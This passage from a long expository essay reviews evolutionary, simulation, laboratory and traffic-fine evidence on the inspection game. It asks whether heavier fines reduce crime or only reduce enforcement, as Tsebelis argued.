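never changes under the two equations. It is largest at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so the population behaves like a walker who follows a contour line around a hill and never climbs it.

The averages over a cycle still equal the equilibrium rates. Dividing the second equation by q(1 − q) gives

d/dt ln(q/(1 − q)) = xr − k.

At the end of a cycle q is back where it began, so the left side adds up to zero. The average of xr − k must also be zero, which means the average crime rate is k/r. The same step applied to the first equation gives an average inspection rate of g/F. Andreozzi (2002), in *Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law*, showed that the average crime rate equals the equilibrium rate for a broad family of learning rules in which behaviour with higher payoffs spreads.

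A heavier fine can still change the size of the swings. Suppose the population is at the old equilibrium for a fine of 6, with 83 per cent inspection, when the fine rises to 25. Crime falls to 0.2 per cent, and inspections then drop below 0.1 per cent. Crime climbs back until 99.8 per cent of people offend, and the cycle begins again. Average crime is 50 per cent both before and after the change. Tsebelis expected crime to fall temporarily and then return to its old level, but under pure imitation it repeatedly overshoots that level.

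Similar cycles arise when the level of policing does not respond to crime. Cressman, Wen and Morrison (1998), in *On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Crime*, took policing and penalties as fixed and let property owners decide how much effort to put into preventing theft. Crime in their model moved in cycles, and its average did not depend on the size of the penalty. More public policing raised average crime up to a threshold level of policing, beyond which crime fell.

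### Learning rules that stop the cycle

Whether the cycle is endless depends on exactly how people learn. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) compares two versions of the replicator equations for a game like matching pennies, which has the same circular structure as the inspection game. The population circles for ever in the standard version, but settles at the equilibrium in an adjusted version where a behaviour spreads according to its payoff relative to the group's average.

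Inspectors may respond to crime figures instead of copying colleagues. In a model by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, citizens imitate one another, while a single inspector, whose costs rise with each extra inspection, always chooses the best inspection rate for the current level of crime. Crime then settles at a stable level. This model seems to describe a police force with a chief and a statistics office better than a model of officers copying each other does.

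They also added social norms to this model. Breaking the law causes discomfort when few others do it, and the discomfort fades once crime is common. Suppose that an offender gains 5 from a crime, minus 3 for discomfort only while the crime rate is below 25 per cent, and that the inspector checks a share of people equal to the crime rate, as in one of their examples. At a fine of 12, crime can be stable at 17 per cent. Cutting the fine to 9 raises crime only to 22 per cent. Cutting it to 7 pushes crime past 25 per cent, the discomfort disappears, and 71 per cent of people offend. Restoring the fine to 12 then lowers crime only to 42 per cent, and the fine has to exceed 20 before the discomfort returns. Two cities with the same fine could therefore have very different crime rates because of their histories.

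### When chance ends the cycle

The replicator equations describe populations so large that chance evens out. In smaller ones, chance meetings push the crime and inspection rates off the path the equations predict. *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (2008) studies a cyclic game between two groups and finds that when people imitate by comparing payoffs, their behaviour drifts away from the equilibrium on average, whatever the size of the population. The swings grow until one behaviour disappears.

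Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated this process for crime. At each step, a randomly chosen citizen and inspector play the inspection game, and so does a second pair. If the second citizen earned more than the first, the first may copy the second, and the same rule applies to the inspectors. The probability of copying is the difference in payoff divided by the largest such difference in the game. The simulation runs until all citizens behave alike and all inspectors behave alike.

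The main simulations had 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. Half the citizens began by offending, and half the inspectors began by inspecting. An inspection cost 1 and catching an offender earned 4, so the equilibrium crime rate was 25 per cent. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of gain and fine, and counted how often crime disappeared.

When the fine was very large, crime almost always disappeared. Suppose the gain from a crime is 5 and the fine is 200. A punished offender who compares payoffs with a law-abiding citizen always copies that citizen, but an inspector who has checked an honest person copies an idle colleague only about once in 200 comparisons. With a fine of 10, the inspector would copy the idle colleague one time in five. The heavy fine therefore leads the last offender to stop committing crimes before inspectors stop checking.

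Both the size of the fine and its ratio to the gain matter here. A fine of 10 did not reliably eliminate crime even when the gain was very small. The starting point also helps eliminate crime, because half of the inspectors are active at the outset, 20 times the equilibrium rate for a gain of 5 and a fine of 200.

Crime also nearly always disappeared when the fine was barely larger than the gain. Inspectors then have to check almost everyone to deter crime, so the cycle passes close to 100 per cent inspection. Sooner or later the last idle inspector happens to start inspecting. From then on every offender is caught and crime dies out, though very slowly because the fine is only a little larger than the gain.

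The worst results came at intermediate fines, where the whole population often ended up offending. Ishikawa and Fontanari conclude that policy should aim for one extreme or the other. The model is weak support for that recommendation. A fine just above the gain stops crime only because everyone is inspected for ever, which is the most expensive way to stop it in the running example.

The fine stopped mattering when inspectors were very rare compared with citizens. One inspector gets the chance to switch at every step, however few there are, so a small group changes its behaviour much faster than a large one. If crime starts below k/r, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so all the inspectors soon stop and everyone then learns to offend. If crime starts above k/r, all the inspectors start checking and crime disappears. Neither the gain nor the fine affects which of these happens. The effect depends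 on the assumption that inspectors learn faster simply because there are fewer of them, and it would vanish if each inspector reconsidered only as often as each citizen.

### Behaviour that cannot come back

All of these endings depend on pure imitation. Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, state the assumption: a strategy that nobody uses can't be copied, so it never returns. After a heavy fine has led the last offender to stop, the inspectors can all stop working, and still nobody offends, although anyone could now gain 5 at no risk. After a light fine has led the last idle inspector to switch, all inspectors keep checking honest people at a loss. They are now committed to inspecting, though they never chose to be, whereas inspectors in the basic game can't commit. When inspectors are rare, they likewise end up all idle or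 all active, and can't change back.

Real drivers don't need to copy anyone to discover that driving faster saves time. Veller and Hayward studied the case where people very occasionally try a random strategy. Each random change then has time to spread or die out before the next one, so the population is nearly always uniform and moves from one uniform state to another.

Under Ishikawa and Fontanari's copying rule, this produces a loop. When all citizens obey and all inspectors are idle, one citizen who tries the offence gains from it, and the other citizens copy. Next, one inspector tries inspecting and catches someone, and the other inspectors copy. One citizen then tries obeying and avoids the fine, and the others copy, so crime disappears. Finally, one inspector tries doing nothing and saves the cost, and the others copy, which restores the first state. Each state lasts until the right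 person experiments. Everybody offends during one wait for an inspector and one for a citizen, and nobody offends during two equally long waits. Crime therefore averages 50 per cent over time, whatever the values of the fine, k and r.

More frequent experiments have a different effect. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, showed that under the two-population replicator equations no mixed equilibrium attracts the populations around it, but that steady random switching can make them settle close to it. If we add, for example, 0.1 · (½ − x) to the first equation of the running example and 0.1 · (½ − q) to the second, crime settles at 48 per cent with a fine of 25 and at 41 per cent with a fine of 100. The fine has some effect because a few inspectors keep checking at random even when they would do better not to,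 and a heavier fine makes those checks deter more crime.

Ishikawa and Fontanari found conditions under which heavy fines end crime, but their result disappears if people can rediscover an offence on their own, however rarely. It therefore does not resolve the paradox for real enforcement.

### Ordinary citizens on a grid

In another group of simulations, people interact only with their neighbours. Perc, Donnay and Helbing (2013), in *Understanding Recurrent Crime as System-Immanent Collective Behavior*, placed simulated people on a square grid and gave them three possible roles. Criminals take from ordinary people, inspectors pay to look for criminals and earn a reward for finding them, and ordinary people do neither. From time to time, each person copies the role of a neighbour, usually one who is doing better, so anyone can become an inspector and there is no separate police force.

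When crime brings little gain and inspections are cheap, the three roles replace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Criminals spread among ordinary people, whom they rob. Inspectors spread among criminals, whom they fine. Ordinary people then spread among inspectors, because they don't pay for inspections, and criminals can rob them again. Crime recurs in waves that travel across the grid. When crime is more tempting, ordinary people die out, leaving criminals and inspectors, or criminals alone.

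Links between distant parts of the grid made the waves larger. Once Perc and colleagues replaced between 5 and 10 per cent of the links with random ones, the swings covered almost the whole population and two of the three roles suddenly died out. The survivors could be the ordinary people or the criminals, depending on the costs and gains.

Perc and colleagues conclude that statements such as "increasing the fine reduces criminal activity" tend to be wrong. However, they measured the gain, the cost of inspection and the reward as multiples of the fine. If the fine rises and the reward stays the same multiple of it, inspectors also receive a larger reward, which reduces crime even in the basic game. Their diagrams show abrupt and uneven effects but don't isolate the effect of a heavier fine.

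Since ordinary people benefit from inspections without paying for them, Perc and Szolnoki (2015), in *A double-edged sword*, let some inspectors pay only a third or two-thirds of the full cost, with proportionally smaller fines and rewards. This graded system drove out ordinary people over a wider range of conditions than uniform punishment did, but it reduced crime only when crime brought little gain. Otherwise, uniform punishment worked as well or better. Crime never disappeared under either system. Past a certain point, raising the reward for inspectors mainly increased the number of ordinary people, who do well where there are many inspectors to replace.

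### From simulations to real offences

In their review *Statistical physics of crime*, D'Orsogna and Perc (2014) argue that such models can help in designing crime prevention. The models are good for testing whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. But none of these simulations uses measured gains, inspection costs or learning speeds, and their time steps do not correspond to real units such as days or years. So a city cannot use them to predict how much crime a given fine would prevent, or when the next wave of crime would come.

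Waves in crime statistics are also weak evidence for any one model. Perc and colleagues cite robbery in the United States, which rose from the 1960s, fluctuated around 200 cases per 100,000 people for some 20 years, and fell in the 1990s. They also list other influences researchers have studied, including unemployment, the age of the population, youth culture and policing strategies, any of which could produce such a rise and fall.

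The timing of inspections would be more informative. In the replicator cycle, inspections are still rising when crime peaks, and they peak after crime has fallen back to its average. If waves of speeding came from drivers and officers responding to each other, traffic records should show patrols lagging behind offences in this way over several cycles. A wave in which patrols stayed constant would need a different explanation.

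## Laboratory tests of the inspection game

Police records miss most offences and rarely show why a patrol was on one road and not another. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the fine and record every inspection and every offence, caught or not. Many laboratory studies of deterrence fix the chance of detection in advance, so they can test Becker's model but not Tsebelis's, which needs inspectors who decide for themselves whether to inspect. Few experiments include such inspectors. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) knew of only two experimental studies of inspection games besides their own when they wrote *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*.

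### Stealing from other players

The most direct test comes from Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. In a computer laboratory at the University of Leipzig, 196 participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds. In every round the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one potential thief and earned 10 if that person had stolen.

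A caught thief paid a fine of 6 or 25 points, depending on the round. These payoffs match the running example, so the mixed equilibrium rates are the same. The victims' losses do not change these rates, because a player's choice to steal or not does not affect their own chance of being robbed.

Rauhut and Junker raised the fine from 6 to 25 after 15 rounds in half the sessions and lowered it from 25 to 6 in the others, which allowed them to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of practice. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

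| | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 6, before the rise | 83% | 48–56% | 50% | 54–66% |
| Fine of 25, after the rise | 20% | 31–40% | 50% | 33–46% |
| Fine of 25, before the cut | 20% | 42–56% | 50% | 44–52% |
| Fine of 6, after the cut | 83% | 54–64% | 50% | 64–72% |

The higher fine reduced both theft and inspection. Tsebelis predicted that it would reduce only inspection, and by much more. In slides he presented in December 2006, Rauhut reported drops of 21 percentage points in theft and 15 in inspection. The mixed equilibrium implies no change in theft and a drop of 63 points in inspection.

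*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009), published the same year, also reports an experiment in which 196 people could steal from each other or inspect, and it reaches the same finding. The 2006 slides describe 96 students who faced the low fine first and 100 who faced the high fine first, with the same payoffs. These numbers match the ten sessions that Rauhut and Junker describe, nine with 20 participants and one with 16. The two articles almost certainly analyse the same data, so they count as one experiment and do not confirm each other.

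Rauhut also compared the participants with a learning model called fictitious play, in which each player responds to how often opponents have chosen each option. He found that people learn slowly in this game. This matters because Tsebelis expected a higher fine to reduce crime at first, and each fine in this experiment lasted only 15 rounds.

The estimates on the slides give his prediction some support. In the sessions where the fine rose, they imply that theft was about a third just after the rise and about a half again 15 rounds later. But they assume the same upward trend at both fines, and at the low fine theft rose from 54 to 72 per cent, further from the predicted 50. In the sessions that began with the high fine, theft stayed at about 48 per cent, close to the prediction. The fine made a difference in those sessions mainly because theft was more common than predicted at the low fine,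 when inspectors checked much less than 83 per cent of the time.

The stakes were small, especially for inspectors. According to the slides, a point was worth 10 cents to a thief and 2 cents to an inspector. A theft therefore earned 50 cents and the heavy fine was 2.50 euros, while an inspection cost 10 cents and catching a thief paid 20 cents. Someone with nothing else to do might pay 10 cents out of curiosity, whereas a police officer who checks a driver gives up other work. Curiosity could explain why inspectors checked more than 20 per cent of the time at the high fine, but not why they checked less than 83 per cent of the time at the low one. The participants were also students, who risked no criminal record or embarrassment at home by stealing in the game. The experiment does not show how people would react to a fine large enough to hurt them.

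### Why the offender's own payoff matters

Similar departures from the mixed equilibrium had already appeared in simpler games. In 2001 the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published results from people who played matching pennies once, for money. In the basic version, one player earned 80 cents if the choices matched and 40 cents if they did not, and the other earned the reverse. Both sides split about evenly between the two options, as the theory predicts. Goeree and Holt then raised the first player's payoff for one of the two matches from 80 to 320 cents. In the mixed equilibrium only the opponent's behaviour changes, and the first player still chooses each option half the time. But 96 per cent of first players chose the option that could pay 320 cents. When that payoff was 44 cents instead, only 8 per cent chose it.

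Economists call this the own-payoff effect. People choose an option more often when their own payoff from it rises, even in games where payoff irrelevance implies that only the opponent's behavior should change. A heavier fine lowers the payoff from stealing, so the effect predicts less theft.

After the rise to 320 cents, 84 per cent of the opponents in these games avoided the side where the first player could win that sum, close to the 87.5 per cent that the theory predicts. So people seem to favour larger possible payoffs themselves and to expect others to do the same.

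Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this behaviour into game theory in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium. In it, players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and a larger advantage makes the better option more likely. Each player also correctly expects how often the other will choose each option, mistakes included. In the version that economists use most, the crime rate x and the inspection rate q satisfy

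x = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(g − qF)))

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(xr − k))).

As before, g − qF is the average advantage of offending and xr − k is the average advantage of inspecting. The number λ measures how strongly people respond to these advantages. If λ is zero, everyone chooses as if by tossing a coin. As λ grows without limit, the two rates approach the mixed equilibrium. The table gives the solutions of the equations for the payoffs of the Leipzig experiment.

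| Response to payoffs (λ) | Inspection, fine 6 | Inspection, fine 25 | Theft, fine 6 | Theft, fine 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 39% | 59% | 28% |
| 1 | 76% | 22% | 61% | 37% |
| No limit | 83% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the theft rate is 50 per cent and the fine is 25. Inspecting then pays as much as not inspecting, so inspectors who go by payoffs check half the time. A thief then loses 7.5 points on average, so fewer people steal. As theft falls, inspecting loses points on average, so inspectors do it less, until both rates settle. Theft ends up below 50 per cent at the high fine and, by the same logic, above 50 per cent at the low one.

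The Leipzig participants mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. Before the fine rose to 25, stealing and inspecting both gained points on average, and participants chose each more than half the time. After the rise, inspectors checked about 36 per cent of the time and thieves stole about 40 per cent of the time. At those rates, a theft lost about 4 points on average and an inspection lost about 1.

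Quantal response equilibrium fits less well for the participants who faced the high fine from the start. They stole about 48 per cent of the time, although a theft lost them about 7 points on average. The model cannot easily account for such frequent theft at that loss. It assumes that players already know the inspection rate, and these participants were still learning it.

### Simulated thieves with faulty judgement

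Rauhut and Junker reached a similar explanation by a different method. They simulated players who remember how often they have met an inspection, or a theft, and respond to that average. They then added random error in two ways, with ω as the share of the decision that is random.

In their bounded learning model, players make errors in their beliefs. A thief mixes the inspection rate experienced so far with a random guess between 0 and 100 per cent, and steals if the resulting estimate makes theft profitable. When thieves only guess, the share who steal is g/F, which is 83 per cent at a fine of 6 and 20 per cent at a fine of 25. Thieves then react to the fine as in Becker's model, and inspectors ignore it. In the bounded decision-making model, players make errors in the choice itself. They add a random number to the payoff they expect from stealing or inspecting and act if the total is positive.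 When choices are completely random, the rates of theft and inspection are both 50 per cent, whatever the fine.

Without error, both models reproduced the mixed equilibrium on average, with theft and inspection fluctuating around it. Adding error only to beliefs did not reproduce the experimental results at any level, but adding it to the whole decision did when error made up about half of the decision.

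The successful model is close to quantal response equilibrium. Once players have enough experience, their beliefs settle at the true rates. With ω at one half, the chance of stealing is then (1 + u)/2, where u is the average payoff from stealing divided by the largest possible result. If the largest possible result is 5 points at the low fine and 20 at the high one, theft and inspection both settle at about 62 per cent with a fine of 6 and about 38 per cent with a fine of 25. Nearly all of these rates are within or close to the observed ranges.

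Dividing by the biggest possible result makes a loss of one point count for a quarter as much at the high fine as at the low one. This is a large part of why the predicted theft rate falls less than it does in the earlier table. Rauhut and Junker say that the kind of error they assumed drives their results. They also chose the value of ω to fit the data and did not test it on a new experiment.

They conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. An alternative explanation is that inspectors enjoy catching a thief more when the fine is heavy, which would reduce theft even if everyone were fully rational. But fully rational inspectors would still cut inspections to 20 per cent at the high fine, and the real inspectors checked far more often. Some kind of imperfect response therefore seems necessary to explain the results.

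### Paying inspectors more

Tsebelis advised changing the inspectors' payoffs, and Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this advice with 200 participants in the same kind of theft game. Larger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as predicted. They also led to more inspections, which the mixed equilibrium does not predict. Rauhut found both a strategic incentive effect, in which a player's payoffs change the opponent's behaviour, and an own incentive effect, in which those payoffs change the player's own behaviour.

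In the running example with a fine of 10, doubling the inspector's reward from 10 to 20 lowers crime from 50 to 25 per cent in the mixed equilibrium and leaves inspection at 50 per cent. In the quantal response equilibrium with λ at 0.2, crime falls only to 42 per cent and inspection rises to 66 per cent. Rewarding inspectors still reduces crime, but by less than Tsebelis calculated and with more inspections.

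Rewards can also come from the fines. Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?*, studied groups of an enforcer, a potential offender and a potential victim, each with 500 points. The enforcer could pay 50 points to create a 50 per cent chance of detection; otherwise there was none. The potential offender saw the enforcer's choice and could then take points from the victim, keeping half of them. A detected offender paid a 250-point fine, which went to a charity in one treatment and to the enforcer in another.

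More enforcers paid for detection when they could keep the fine. The increase was largest among people who scored low on a questionnaire about the wrongness of acts such as drunk driving. This supports the premise that rewards linked to fines increase enforcement, but it also suggests that such rewards attract less scrupulous enforcers.

Baumann and colleagues also found a weakly greater deterrent effect when the enforcer kept the money, even though the chance of detection and the fine were the same. One explanation that fits their data is that offenders dislike falling behind an enforcer who gains from their fine. In the inspection game, offenders do not care who receives the money. Participants could also see the detection rate, so the experiment tests the case where enforcers move first and stick to their choice.

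### Employers and employees

Several experiments use a workplace version of the game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and at the same time an employer chooses whether to inspect. In the version used by Nosenzo and colleagues, the wage is 20, working costs the employee 15, and an inspection costs the employer 15. An employee caught shirking loses the wage. In the notation of the basic game, g and k are 15 while F and r are 20, so the equilibrium rates of shirking and inspection are both 75 per cent.

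If a shirker who is caught must also pay the employer a fine of 10, catching someone is worth 30 to the employer, and the equilibrium rates of shirking and inspection both fall to 15/30, or 50 per cent. If the employer must instead pay a bonus of 10 to anyone found working, inspecting an honest employee costs 25, so the employer inspects only if more people shirk. The equilibrium shirking rate then rises to 25/30, or 83 per cent, while the inspection rate falls to 50 per cent.

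| | Inspection rate | Shirking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of wage only | 75% | 75% |
| Plus a fine of 10, paid to the employer | 50% | 50% |
| Plus a bonus of 10, paid by the employer | 50% | 83% |

In theory, then, bonuses for compliance reduce compliance. *Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested this with fines and bonuses that transferred money between the two players. Fines reduced non-compliance, as predicted, and also reduced inspections. Bonuses affected compliance much less than the theory predicted. The own-payoff effect may explain why, because a bonus makes working more attractive to the employee, which counteracts the effect of fewer inspections.

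In that experiment the employer received the fine, so a larger fine also raised the reward for catching someone. The success of fines there is therefore consistent with Tsebelis. In the Leipzig experiment the inspector's reward was the same at both fines, so the fall in theft there is stronger evidence against payoff irrelevance.

In their 2016 experiment, Nosenzo and colleagues put 178 people at the University of Nottingham into 89 fixed pairs, each with an employer and an employee. The pairs played at least 70 rounds, and from round 70 on, each round had a one in five chance of being the last. In some treatments, the employer could choose to spend up to 5 points after each round to reduce or increase the employee's earnings by three times as much. Some employers could do this only after an inspection, and others after any round. Another 72 people took part in treatments that allowed both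 penalties and bonuses.

| Employer's options | Inspection rate | Shirking rate | Employer's earnings per round | Employee's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of wage only | 70% | 46% | 22.8 | 20.1 |
| Penalties, after an inspection | 56% | 29% | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| Bonuses, after an inspection | 76% | 29% | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| Both, after an inspection | 66% | 31% | 25.0 | 22.1 |
| Penalties, at any time | 55% | 29% | 27.1 | 19.7 |
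| Bonuses, at any time | 32% | 15% | 33.0 | 29.5 |
| Both, at any time | 20% | 11% | 35.5 | 29.2 |

If the pairs had met only once, selfish employers would never have paid to penalise or reward anyone, and the inspection and shirking rates would both have been 75 per cent in every row. Employees shirked far less than that, even when employers could not penalise or reward them. At a shirking rate of 46 per cent, an inspection cost the employer on average about 6 points more than it saved, yet employers inspected 70 per cent of the time. Random error cannot explain this, because employers who made errors but still chose the better option more often would have inspected less than half the time. More likely, employers inspected partly to keep their employees working, since they faced the same employee again in the next round. Repeated dealings with the public could let a police chief make the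 same kind of commitment.

The option to penalise cut shirking from 46 to 29 per cent. Yet employees who had just received the largest penalty after an inspection shirked again about half the time, much like caught shirkers whom the employer had not penalised. Comparing each employee's behaviour across rounds gave the same result. Nosenzo and colleagues conclude that penalties work mainly as a threat. Bonuses reduced shirking when employers paid them. Where employers could pay a bonus at any time, employees who had worked without an inspection shirked in the next round 2 per cent of the time after the largest bonus and 32 per cent of the time after no bonus.

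The best results in the table are hard to transfer to policing. An employer can tell from the round's earnings whether the employee worked, and so can pay a bonus without inspecting. Police don't know whether a driver kept to the speed limit unless they check, so they could reward good driving only by checking more people. This is like the treatment with bonuses after an inspection, which had the highest inspection rate.

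The players in Nottingham could also see both sides' payoffs, and they answered questions about the rules before they began. An officer does not know what a driver gains by speeding, and few drivers know what an officer gains from a ticket. Seeing the payoffs should make it easier to anticipate the other side, which probably brings behaviour closer to the mixed equilibrium than it would be on a road. An experiment that hid each side's payoffs from the other could test this.

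### Do heavier sanctions mean more detection?

*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) measured what offenders infer about detection when they can see only the sanction. The experiment was run online with 675 people, mostly students, in groups of three who played once. Each group had 1,500 points, worth almost 9 euros, set aside for the German Red Cross. One member, the potential offender, could take this money. If the theft was detected, the charity received its money and the offender paid a sanction of 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points.

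Another member, the enforcer, chose a detection probability between 25 and 85 per cent, paying more for a higher one. The potential offender saw the sanction but not the detection probability. In one version of the experiment, the third member chose the sanction. In another, the enforcer also chose the sanction and shared the costs with the third member. In the remaining version, a computer drew the sanction at random.

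Taking the money is unprofitable on average if the detection probability exceeds 1,500/(1,500 + s), where s is the sanction. This threshold is 94 per cent at the lowest sanction, a detection probability no enforcer could reach, and 68, 54 and 44 per cent at the three higher sanctions. Between 700 and 1,900 points, a heavier sanction would therefore allow an enforcer to deter taking with a lower detection probability.

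When a person had chosen the sanction, enforcers did the opposite and chose more detection at higher sanctions, whether they or another group member had set it. When the computer had drawn the sanction, detection did not rise with it, and many enforcers chose the lowest level of detection regardless of the sanction.

Friehe and colleagues attribute this to how enforcers feel about catching a thief. A high sanction that someone sets deliberately, rather than one drawn at random, shows that theft is serious and so makes a catch more satisfying to the enforcer. If real inspectors feel this way, their reward for a catch rises with the fine even when their pay does not, and the crime rate k/r falls.

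The evidence for the increase is limited at the highest sanctions. Sanctions were expensive to set, so only 23 of the 151 groups in which a person chose the sanction had one of 1,300 points, and only 4 had one of 1,900. Where the enforcer chose both the sanction and the detection probability, strict people may have set both high. The version in which another member set the sanction avoids this problem, but it had only 11 groups at the two highest levels.

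The game also leaves out the mechanism Tsebelis had in mind. Enforcers earned nothing for a catch, so a purely selfish one would always have bought the least detection. They could not discourage theft by paying for more detection, since the potential offender did not see their choice. They also could not cut back after seeing theft become rare, because there was only one round. The experiment therefore measures how enforcers first react to a heavy sanction, not the behavior both sides would eventually settle into.

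Before deciding whether to take the money, potential offenders guessed the detection probability for each of the four sanctions. A correct guess could earn them 2,000 points, or almost 12 euros. Their average guess hardly changed with the sanction. From the lowest sanction to the highest, it rose by 2.5 percentage points when another member set the sanction, rose by 3 when the enforcer set it, and fell by 5 when the computer drew it. The differences between the three versions were not statistically significant.

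The flat average hides disagreement among potential offenders. About 34 per cent expected detection to rise with the sanction, 33 per cent expected it to fall, and 20 per cent expected no change. The rest showed no clear pattern. Roughly equal numbers of participants therefore held expectations consistent with each of the two main theories about enforcement.

Heavier sanctions still reduced theft. In the version where another member set the sanction, the estimates imply that 74 per cent of people who expected a detection probability below 55 per cent would take the money at a sanction of 100, 48 per cent at 700, and 32 per cent at 1,300. The figure for 1,900 is 39 per cent, but it rests on few cases. Who had set the sanction made no difference once the analysis accounted for its size.

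These offenders behaved much like the ones in Becker's model. They played only one round, so they could not learn how enforcers respond to the sanction. For crime to return after a fine goes up, as Tsebelis argued it would, offenders have to discover that inspections have become rarer. In Leipzig, thieves learned after every round whether their inspector had checked them. Drivers rarely get such clear information, so a higher fine might deter them for much longer than it would deter people in a laboratory.

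## Traffic fines: what happened when penalties rose

Traffic fines are the closest thing outside the laboratory to these experiments. A new fine takes effect on a known date, roadside instruments record the speeds of drivers the police don't stop, and speeding was Tsebelis's example. The classical model predicts less speeding after a fine goes up. In the inspection game, the police respond by enforcing less until speeding returns to its old level, so a proper test needs data on both police and drivers.

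### Do the police cut back?

Two Norwegian researchers, Torkel Bjørnskau and Rune Elvik, applied the game to drivers and police in a 1992 article on whether enforcement can permanently reduce accidents. In their model, drivers speed less when the police check more, and the police check less when drivers speed less. *Speed enforcement in Norway* (2015) tests both links with data on speeding and the risk of being caught, using one statistical model to explain changes in speeding and another to explain changes in enforcement. Both gave results in the predicted direction, but those for enforcement were not statistically significant.

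This is weak evidence either way, because some of the variables are unreliable and police and drivers influence each other's behaviour. If the police send patrols to roads where speeding is getting worse, patrols and speeding will rise together in the records, even if every patrol slows drivers down.

German records show more directly what one police unit did after fines rose. *Bunching on the Autobahn?* (Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel, 2017) uses data from a unit that monitors 575 kilometres of motorway in North Rhine-Westphalia. In February 2009 Germany raised its fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit by 41 to 56 per cent. Penalty points, driving bans and fines for slower speeding stayed the same. The unit held 33.7 mobile speed camera sessions a month before the reform and 24.9 in 2009, a fall of 26 per cent. The average session lasted about three and a half hours in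 both periods.

The inspection game predicts a fall in inspections of about this size. If the inspection rate is g/F, raising the fine F by 41 to 56 per cent should reduce inspections by 29 to 36 per cent. The game also predicts that speeding will return to its old level, but speeding was about a quarter lower at every threshold.

| Speed over the limit | Fine just above this speed, before | Fine just above this speed, after | Drivers above this speed, before | Drivers above this speed, after |
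|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | €63.50 | €93.50 | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 25 km/h | €73.50 | €103.50 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 km/h | €98.50 | €143.50 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 40 km/h | €123.50 | €183.50 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The shares are averages over 843 sessions before the reform and 296 after. Speeding varies a lot from session to session, but with so many sessions, chance is unlikely to explain the change. If the sessions are independent, the fall in the first row is between about 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points.

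It is harder to say that the fines caused the fall. Traxler and colleagues compared sessions held at similar times and in similar weather, and the pattern remained. But they had no comparison group of roads where fines stayed the same, and their earlier data end in 2006, more than two years before the reform, so speeding may have been falling anyway. In 2013, four years after the change, they also asked about 1,000 German drivers what they would be fined at various speeds. The typical answer was still closer to the old fines than to the new ones.

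If the chance of being caught fell in proportion to the number of sessions, the 47 per cent rise in the fine and the 26 per cent fall in sessions together raised the expected fine by only 9 per cent. A drop of a quarter in speeding would be a very large response to that increase. Speeding might have fallen that much if drivers had heard of the reform but could not see that the police were out less often, or if they were slowing down for other reasons.

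The cause of the police cutback is also uncertain. The unit may have found fewer speeders and turned to other work, as Tsebelis would expect. It may instead have lost staff or moved its cameras to roads outside the data, which cover only stretches with a limit of 100 km/h. The police also became less likely to ignore everyone below a high threshold such as 121 km/h, so some sessions caught a wider range of speeders.

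Higher fines can lead police to enforce more, not less, when the money reaches their employer. Several Florida towns greatly reduced traffic enforcement after the state limited their revenue from fines, and accidents increased. This fits the version of the inspection game in which the inspector's reward rises with the fine and heavier fines therefore reduce speeding.

### Small, medium and large increases

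Few studies have police records like the German ones, and most measure only what drivers did. *Association between increase in fixed penalties and road safety outcomes* (2016), a meta-analysis, combines nine studies of compliance and four of accidents. Violations fell when fines rose by up to about 100 per cent, but not when they rose by more. The fall in fatal accidents ranged from less than 1 per cent to 12 per cent across studies.

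In *Increasing traffic fines*, Goldenbeld gives narrower bands from the same year's meta-analysis. Increases of up to 50 per cent had no effect on violations, while increases of 50 to 100 per cent were associated with a 15 per cent fall, which implies an elasticity between 0.15 and 0.3. The German result, a fall of about 25 per cent after a rise of about 45 per cent, implies an elasticity above 0.5, which looks unusually large by comparison.

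Neither model predicts that only medium-sized increases work. In the classical model, larger increases deter more, and in the basic inspection game, no increase deters for long once the fine exceeds the gain. The flat result for the largest increases resembles the earlier example of a population with mixed gains, in which only the first increases reduced crime. But that example concerns the level of the fine, whereas the meta-analysis sorted studies by percentage increase, and a fine that has tripled may still be small.

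The pattern may also be an accident of the data. The nine studies are split across three bands, which leaves about three in each, and most did not control well for other influences on driving. Governments may also choose the steepest increases where violations are already rising, which would hide any benefit. The meta-analysis describes its estimates as provisional and warns that they may not be causal. *Behavioral responses to fines* (Ferro, 2026), a study of speed cameras in Bogotá, raises another possibility, that a fine's deterrent effect depends on whether drivers think the amount is fair. Very large increases are the most likely to seem unfair.

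### Roads with cameras and roads without

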